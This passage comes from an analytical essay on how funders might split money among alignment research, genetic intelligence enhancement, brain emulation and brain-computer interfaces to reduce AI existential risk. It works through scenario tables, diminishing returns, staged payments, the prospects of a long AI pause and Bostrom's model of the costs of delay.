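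His timeline for the technology looks too optimistic. He thought whole primate brains might be mapped in the 2020s and human brains in the 2030s, but the NIH plans only to have the infrastructure for mapping a mouse brain by 2033. His argument about what to study first does not depend on those dates, and mapping just the hypothalamus and brainstem would be a far smaller project.

An emulated researcher has to be able to learn, so a project to build one would have to discover how neurons change with experience. This is the knowledge Byrnes most wants to delay and the kind of partial result the essayist fears. Funders can support brain mapping while avoiding research on learning, but that will not produce a useful emulated researcher.

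### Would enhanced people build AGI faster?

Genetic enhancement carries a similar risk, since parents and governments cannot choose what clever children will work on. TsviBT has written an essay on each side of the question.

Besides claiming that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones, TsviBT uses a thought experiment called the reversal test. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would lower the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so raising it would probably lower the risk. He also expects millions of gifted people to cure diseases and create wealth, which would weaken the main public argument for building AGI. If nearly all the people who were obviously smarter than today's AI developers called AGI too dangerous to build, developers would find it harder to keep up their morale.

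He sets out the opposite case in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, though he says he does not believe all of it. He separates AI research into "Red" work, which scales up proven methods with huge computing budgets, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas. More intelligence would speed up Blue research most, because a shortage of ideas limits it more than a shortage of money does. Blue research is also harder to regulate, because inspectors can find a large data centre but not someone thinking at home with an ordinary computer.

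Regulation might not keep pace with AI research. Passing a law takes persuasion, negotiation and time for officials to understand the danger, and most of those officials would not be enhanced.

Extra talent may also help alignment less than it helps AI development. An AI developer can try many ideas at once, quickly see which ones work and combine them. An alignment researcher often has to understand why earlier approaches failed before making any progress, and the most important problems may not appear until AGI exists. So even if enhanced people split evenly between the two fields, AI development could gain more.

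Speeding up alignment research and AI development equally doesn't change which finishes first. Suppose that when the first enhanced researchers start work, alignment would take another 40 years without them and AGI another 20. If they double the speed of both, alignment takes 20 years and AGI takes 10, so AGI still comes first and arrives a decade sooner. Alignment comes first only if they speed it up more than twice as much as AI development. For example, if they made alignment five times faster and AI development twice as fast, alignment would take eight years and AGI ten.

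TsviBT suggests that alignment benefits mainly from extremely smart people, while AI development also benefits from larger numbers of moderately smart ones. If he is right, the enhancement already on sale could increase AI risk by adding a few IQ points to many children, even if a small group of exceptional thinkers would reduce it. His reversal test doesn't distinguish between these cases.

A commenter objected more directly that several million people already have an IQ above 145, according to rough estimates the commenter got from AI models, and almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. This suggests that good judgement about which problems matter does not rise much with IQ. Most of these people began their careers before AI looked dangerous. A generation that grew up with the issue might choose differently, though it would also grow up seeing how much AI companies pay.

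The people who would decide this question have not been born, and the AI industry may be very different by the time they start work. TsviBT's case that enhancement would help on balance is reasonable for very large gains, especially if governments have already restricted AI development, but much weaker for small gains during a race to build AGI.

### The risk of harm from alignment research

Alignment research can backfire too. In the discussion under Hazem's estimate, Michael Dickens wrote that much past safety work did harm because it made AI products easier to sell and sped up their development. He also worried that work on today's models takes people away from harder long-term problems. Yudkowsky argued that even useless research does harm by distracting people and encouraging false hope.

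Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, includes this possibility in its software for comparing charitable projects. According to another commenter on Hazem's post, the default settings give a small AI safety project a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that it is good. A bad effect is 30% as large as a good one, so the average effect, as a share of a good one, is

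0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.61

instead of 0.7. On these settings the possibility of harm reduces the expected benefit by only 13%. If bad effects were as large as good ones, the figure would be 0.4. If they were also more likely than good ones, the project would be worse than nothing, and a larger budget would only increase the damage.

Dickens doubted that adjusting such settings was the best response. He advised people entering the field to work out why earlier safety research had done harm and how their own work would avoid it. Funders could ask the same of applicants. An alignment project that mainly makes a company's next product more reliable is more likely to speed up AI than one that tests whether a model is hiding its goals.

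## Dividing money when the date of AGI is unknown

A funder who does not know when AGI will arrive can still choose where to spend by estimating what each route would achieve in a few possible futures, judging how likely each future is, and comparing the routes' probability-weighted averages. The estimates are rough, but making them shows which disagreements would change the choice.

### Three futures and four routes

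In the first future, AGI arrives within about ten years. In the second, AGI is just as close, but governments halt its development for 20 years on average. In the third, AGI arrives between 2050 and 2100, with every year equally likely. The table gives illustrative values for how many basis points of existential risk each route removes per billion dollars.

| Route | AGI soon | AGI soon but paused | AGI late |
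|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Genetic enhancement | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Brain emulation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Brain-computer interfaces | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The alignment row uses Hazem's assumption about gradual benefits. The field's assumed total spending by the time AGI arrives is $10 billion in the first future, $30 billion in the second and $70 billion in the third. A later AGI gives other people more time to fund the same work.

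For genetic enhancement, suppose again that $1 billion lets the first enhanced researchers start work in 32 years instead of 42. In the late future those ten years are a fifth of the period in which AGI might arrive, so the researchers' chance of being in time rises by 20 percentage points. Add an even chance that the method works, a 10% chance that the researchers help, and 1,000 basis points at stake:

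0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 basis points.

The emulation row is based on the assumptions that $100 million saves a year and that there is a one in ten chance somebody pays for the rest of the programme. The BCI row is a pure guess, because nobody can say how much progress a given sum would produce. Its value in the first column is small but not zero because existing devices might already have nearly enough connections.

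One funder might assign a 70% probability to AGI soon, 10% to a pause and 20% to late AGI, while another might assign them 30%, 10% and 60%.

| Route | Funder who expects AGI soon | Funder who expects AGI late |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| Genetic enhancement | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Brain emulation | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Brain-computer interfaces | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Alignment research and genetic enhancement swap ranks between the two funders. If the chance of a pause stays at 10%, genetic enhancement overtakes alignment research when the chance of late AGI passes 38%. The even mixture of forecasts used earlier gives a 28% chance of no AGI by 2050, which would put alignment first. Emulation ranks below genetic enhancement for both funders, and no other probabilities could put it ahead, because it does no better than genetic enhancement in any of the three futures.

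Changing the values in the first table can matter more than changing the probabilities. TsviBT has said that more money for alignment research "basically doesn't help at the moment", and he would rather the next dollar went to enhancement or to a global ban on AGI research. Someone who agrees would put zeros in the alignment row, and genetic enhancement would then come first for both funders. Someone who thinks enhanced people would mostly speed up AI development would put negative numbers in the genetic row. A new forecast of AGI wouldn't change either person's mind.

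### When to split the money

A funder who cares only about the expected reduction in risk has no reason to hedge for its own sake. If every dollar given to a route did as much good as the one before it, that funder should give everything to the best route. Zucco, however, argues that enhancement, which he calls a secondary strategy, deserves some money as a hedge, much as investors spread their money to avoid losing all of it.

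In practice, returns usually diminish. In the memo's estimate for emulation, the first $10 million did as much good as the next $90 million. Suppose that in genetic enhancement, too, a funder has to spend four times as much to do twice as much good. If s is the number of billions spent, the funder who expects AGI soon removes 2.4 × √s basis points. Alignment is a much bigger field, so one more billion barely changes its returns, and 5.3 basis points per billion is a fair approximation throughout. The best split is the one where the last dollar does equal good on both routes:

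2.4 ÷ (2√s) = 5.3, so s ≈ 0.05.

With $1 billion to spend, this funder should give about $50 million to genetic enhancement and $950 million to alignment research, which raises the total reduction from 5.3 to about 5.6 basis points. The funder who expects late AGI should give the whole billion to genetic enhancement, if researchers could find good uses for it. Both funders would therefore pay for the first $50 million of genetic research, but they disagree about the rest. The next steps that GeneSmith and kman priced came to about $65 million.

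That agreement depends partly on the square root, which makes the first few dollars on any route extremely valuable. The funder who expects AGI soon should give nothing to the genetic route if even its best project removed only 4 basis points per billion dollars, or if investors would pay for the best projects anyway.

Small donors also shouldn't split their money. A gift of $10,000 doesn't noticeably change the returns on any route, so all of it should go to whichever route is best at the time. Splitting is a mistake too when programmes are worth little until they are complete. Two half-finished scans of human brains would be of little use, so a funder with enough money for one scan should not start two.

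Some funders already divide money in roughly this way, using a method called the S-Process, which Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund developed. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026) describes a new platform that uses it. Each participant draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good they expect each further dollar to do. The funders then take turns giving to the applicant whose next dollar would do the most good according to the curves. Each further dollar to an applicant is expected to do less good as its grant grows, so the money spreads across applicants even if no funder set out to diversify.

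### Paying in stages

A funder can also hold back most of the money until an early result comes in. The first payment can be worthwhile even if the whole programme looks like a poor investment today, because the result helps the funder decide whether to continue.

Emulation is the clearest case. Schons thinks the first milestone, an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, would cost about $100 million. Suppose there is a 30% chance that this works, and a 30% chance that by then a pause or new evidence has made AGI look decades away. If both happen, another $30 billion buys an even chance of a human emulation in time to matter.

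On the memo's assumptions, a finished emulation would remove 100 basis points on average (a 10% chance of removing 1,000). At $1 billion per basis point, the top of Zhang's range, that is worth $100 billion. The two ways of paying compare as follows:

everything now: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × $100 billion − $30.1 billion = −$25.6 billion

in stages: 0.3 × 0.3 × (0.5 × $100 billion − $30 billion) − $0.1 billion = $1.7 billion

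The staged plan does better because it avoids spending $30 billion in the 91% of cases where the animal emulation fails or AGI still looks close.

A private donor should expect much less than $1.7 billion of value, since somebody else would have to supply the $30 billion. If the chance of that is one in ten, the value falls to $80 million. At Zhang's lower price of $100 million per basis point, a human emulation would be worth only $10 billion. Paying $30 billion for an even chance of one would then not be worthwhile, however well the animal emulation went, so the first payment would buy information that could not change the decision. The calculation also leaves out any harm from failure. The essayist who fears partial emulations would object that a working model of a fly might help AI developers even if the programme stopped there.

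In genetic enhancement, the equivalent gate is the epigenetic problem of getting an altered cell to develop into a healthy baby. Suppose $50 million has a 25% chance of solving it in monkeys. Human development and trials then cost $500 million and a thousand children cost $250 million. Under the even mixture of forecasts, the fast schedule has a 28% chance of beating AGI. If the remaining steps have an even chance of working, and success is again worth 100 basis points, solving the problem leads to an expected 14 basis points, worth $14 billion. The sums are

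everything now: 0.25 × $14 billion − $0.8 billion = $2.7 billion

in stages: 0.25 × ($14 billion − $0.75 billion) − $0.05 billion ≈ $3.3 billion

Staging helps much less here because the second payment is small compared with what it might achieve. Each year of delay also lowers the chance of beating AGI by about 1.1 percentage points, a loss worth roughly $0.14 billion, so a delay of more than about four years would cancel the saving from staging.

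The gate should therefore apply to only some kinds of spending. Researchers can collect DNA and test results, or learn to make more edits per cell, while the monkey experiments are still running. Pregnancies have to wait until those experiments produce healthy monkeys, even if the calculations favor starting sooner, because the risk falls on children who had no say in it.

### A pause long enough for children to grow up

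Genetic enhancement gets 4 basis points per billion in the paused future only because the pause lasts 20 years on average. If the pause has a constant chance of collapse, as the memo assumes for emulation, the figure is 1.3 for an average pause of ten years and less than 0.1 for five. Alignment researchers, in contrast, could use even a few extra months.

How much the possibility of a pause matters depends on when a funder expects AGI without one. The funder who expects AGI soon still gives late AGI a 20% chance, and most of the value of genetic enhancement comes from that case. Ruling out a pause and moving its 10% to AGI soon lowers the average only from 2.4 to 2.0. But if a funder is certain that AGI will arrive within ten years unless governments stop it, a slow route helps only if there is a pause. Funding a slow route would then be the kind of bet on a long timeline that Cook and Corlouer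 found is usually a mistake.

TsviBT thinks visible progress on enhancement might also make a pause easier to accept, long before the first enhanced child starts work. A pause only postpones the danger unless people are better able to make AI safe when it ends, and enhancement offers a way to improve that ability.

This benefit could be as large as the direct one. If a 20-year pause would remove 200 basis points of risk, and $100 million of visible progress raised the chance of a pause by 0.1 percentage points, that spending would reduce expected risk by 0.2 basis points. This is 2 basis points per billion dollars, close to the 2.4 in the table for the funder who expects AGI soon. But no evidence supports the 0.1-point estimate, and the true figure could easily be zero.

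Zucco doubts that society would give up AGI if it could get there first. TsviBT replied that he was quite uncertain about this, and he urged someone else to study what would make AI researchers quit. Zucco also fears that authoritarian governments would impose enhancements on their citizens to make their countries more competitive, which might force democracies to follow. If he is right, enhancement could damage the international cooperation that a long pause would need.

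The kind of pause also matters, because not every kind could last a generation. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) distinguishes three. A leading developer could stop and use up its lead, but such leads are currently only a few months. One government could impose a moratorium, which could last longer, although development might continue elsewhere or move into the military. Or many countries could agree on a ban and inspect each other's data centres.

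Only an international ban seems capable of lasting 20 years or more, and Bostrom lists many ways it could fail. Some countries might cheat. Hardware and algorithms could keep improving during the ban, until dangerous systems ran on consumer computers or AI leapt ahead suddenly when the ban ended. A ban could also last too long. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, they may always prefer to wait a little longer, and so may their successors.

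A pause lasting a generation therefore looks unlikely, and 10% may be too high. Supporters of enhancement can reasonably answer that a disaster could quickly change political views about AI. But the ban would have to stay in place for decades after the alarm that led to it had faded.

### What waiting costs people alive now

Calculations in basis points measure only the chance of catastrophe, so they leave out any other harm from delay. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal.

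His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that building superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

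The choice is less stark if people can wait while the technology becomes safer. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe today and r the continuous rate at which research reduces it. People die at a rate m₀ = 1/40 a year before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. Life expectancy is then highest with a delay of

t = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)),

or no delay if that is negative. The table applies this formula.

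| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9 years | 4 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay is best only when the risk is high and progress reduces it slowly. If progress is fast, a long wait is unnecessary, and if it is very slow, waiting is often pointless.

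The same assumptions give a test for genetic enhancement. On the fast schedule, enhanced researchers start work in 24 years, by which time 45% of the people in the model have died. Suppose the researchers then remove all the risk immediately. Waiting for them gives a life expectancy of

18 + 0.55 × 1,400 ≈ 790 years,

where the 18 is the average number of years people live during the wait. Launching today gives (1 − p₀) × 1,400, which is lower only if the risk today is above about 44%. On the 42-year schedule it would have to be above 63%. So a person who puts the risk at 10% or 20%, and who cares only about people now alive, should not want to wait for enhanced children even if they were certain to succeed.

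Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is far higher. At a 95% risk, launching today gives 70 years, and waiting 24 years is better if the enhanced researchers raise the chance of success from 5% to at least 7%. Their plan can therefore pass even Bostrom's test if they are right about the danger.

These results depend heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom deliberately leaves out people not yet born. If future generations count as much as people alive today, extinction would be far worse than a few decades of delay, and he notes that very long delays can then be best. His simple model also values each extra year of life equally. When he gives later years less weight, or supposes that people dislike gambling with their lives, the best delays get longer. Giving priority to the worst off makes them shorter, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

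If treatments developed without AGI greatly slowed ageing, people alive now would lose much less by waiting decades for safer AI. A funder who wanted a long pause might therefore have a reason to support research on ageing.

Bostrom prefers to move quickly until AGI is possible and then pause briefly before deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest at that point, because researchers could test the real system and get help from it. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. That would suit alignment research very well and might be long enough for emulation, which would take 7 to 20 months with AGI's help, according to the memo. But it would be far too short for genetically enhanced children to grow up.

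He warns that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, since nobody can simply choose the date of AGI. The models also assume that safety improves at a predictable rate. If the core of alignment is too hard for anyone now alive, the risk might hardly fall for decades and then drop sharply when smarter people arrived. His smooth formula does not allow for that pattern.

### What funders do

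Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, divides Tallinn's priorities into "restrictive" efforts, such as limits on training and a global off switch, and "constructive" ones, which include collective intelligence enhancement. This combination fits the scenario table, since restrictions on AI would give the slower routes more time.

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund opened a separate grant round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with an estimated budget of $2–4 million, a tenth of the $20–40 million it planned to give across all its rounds. Charities and companies could apply for funding for technical research or philosophical work on how people should use the technology. Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November.

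The announcement describes intelligence enhancement as a way for humans to "keep pace with AI, both economically and ecologically". This argument is weaker than TsviBT's because it is directly open to Shulman's objection that enhanced people could not keep up for long.

TsviBT is one of the round's recommenders, though he cannot approve grants alone. He wants projects that remove a specific obstacle to very large gains in ability and has little interest in small gains. He favours genetic methods because he thinks they are the most likely to work. He would support BCI projects that investigated how a device could make anyone much smarter. He is sceptical of emulation, mainly because he considers it dangerous, and says an applicant would first have to change his mind about its safety.

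The final sum in a Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round could exceed the estimate. A themed round in 2024 on hardware controls for AI totaled $4.1 million, against an estimate of $1–4 million (SFF, *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*). Recommended grants in the main 2025 round came to $34.33 million, well above the expected $10–20 million (SFF, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). About $29 million of that went to AI, according to Garcia's *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

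A few million dollars is reasonable for a first stage. It could pay for a year's work on chromosome selection, or for the $4 million marmoset experiment that Velychko wanted. It could not pay for an emulated fly, and it is less than half a percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. In the example above, a funder with $1 billion who expected AGI soon would still have given genetic research more than ten times as much. The large grant-makers may have good reasons for giving less, such as doubts about whether enhanced people would make AI safer, or a belief that investors will pay for the work. Expecting AGI soon would justify giving less only if they were nearly certain of it.
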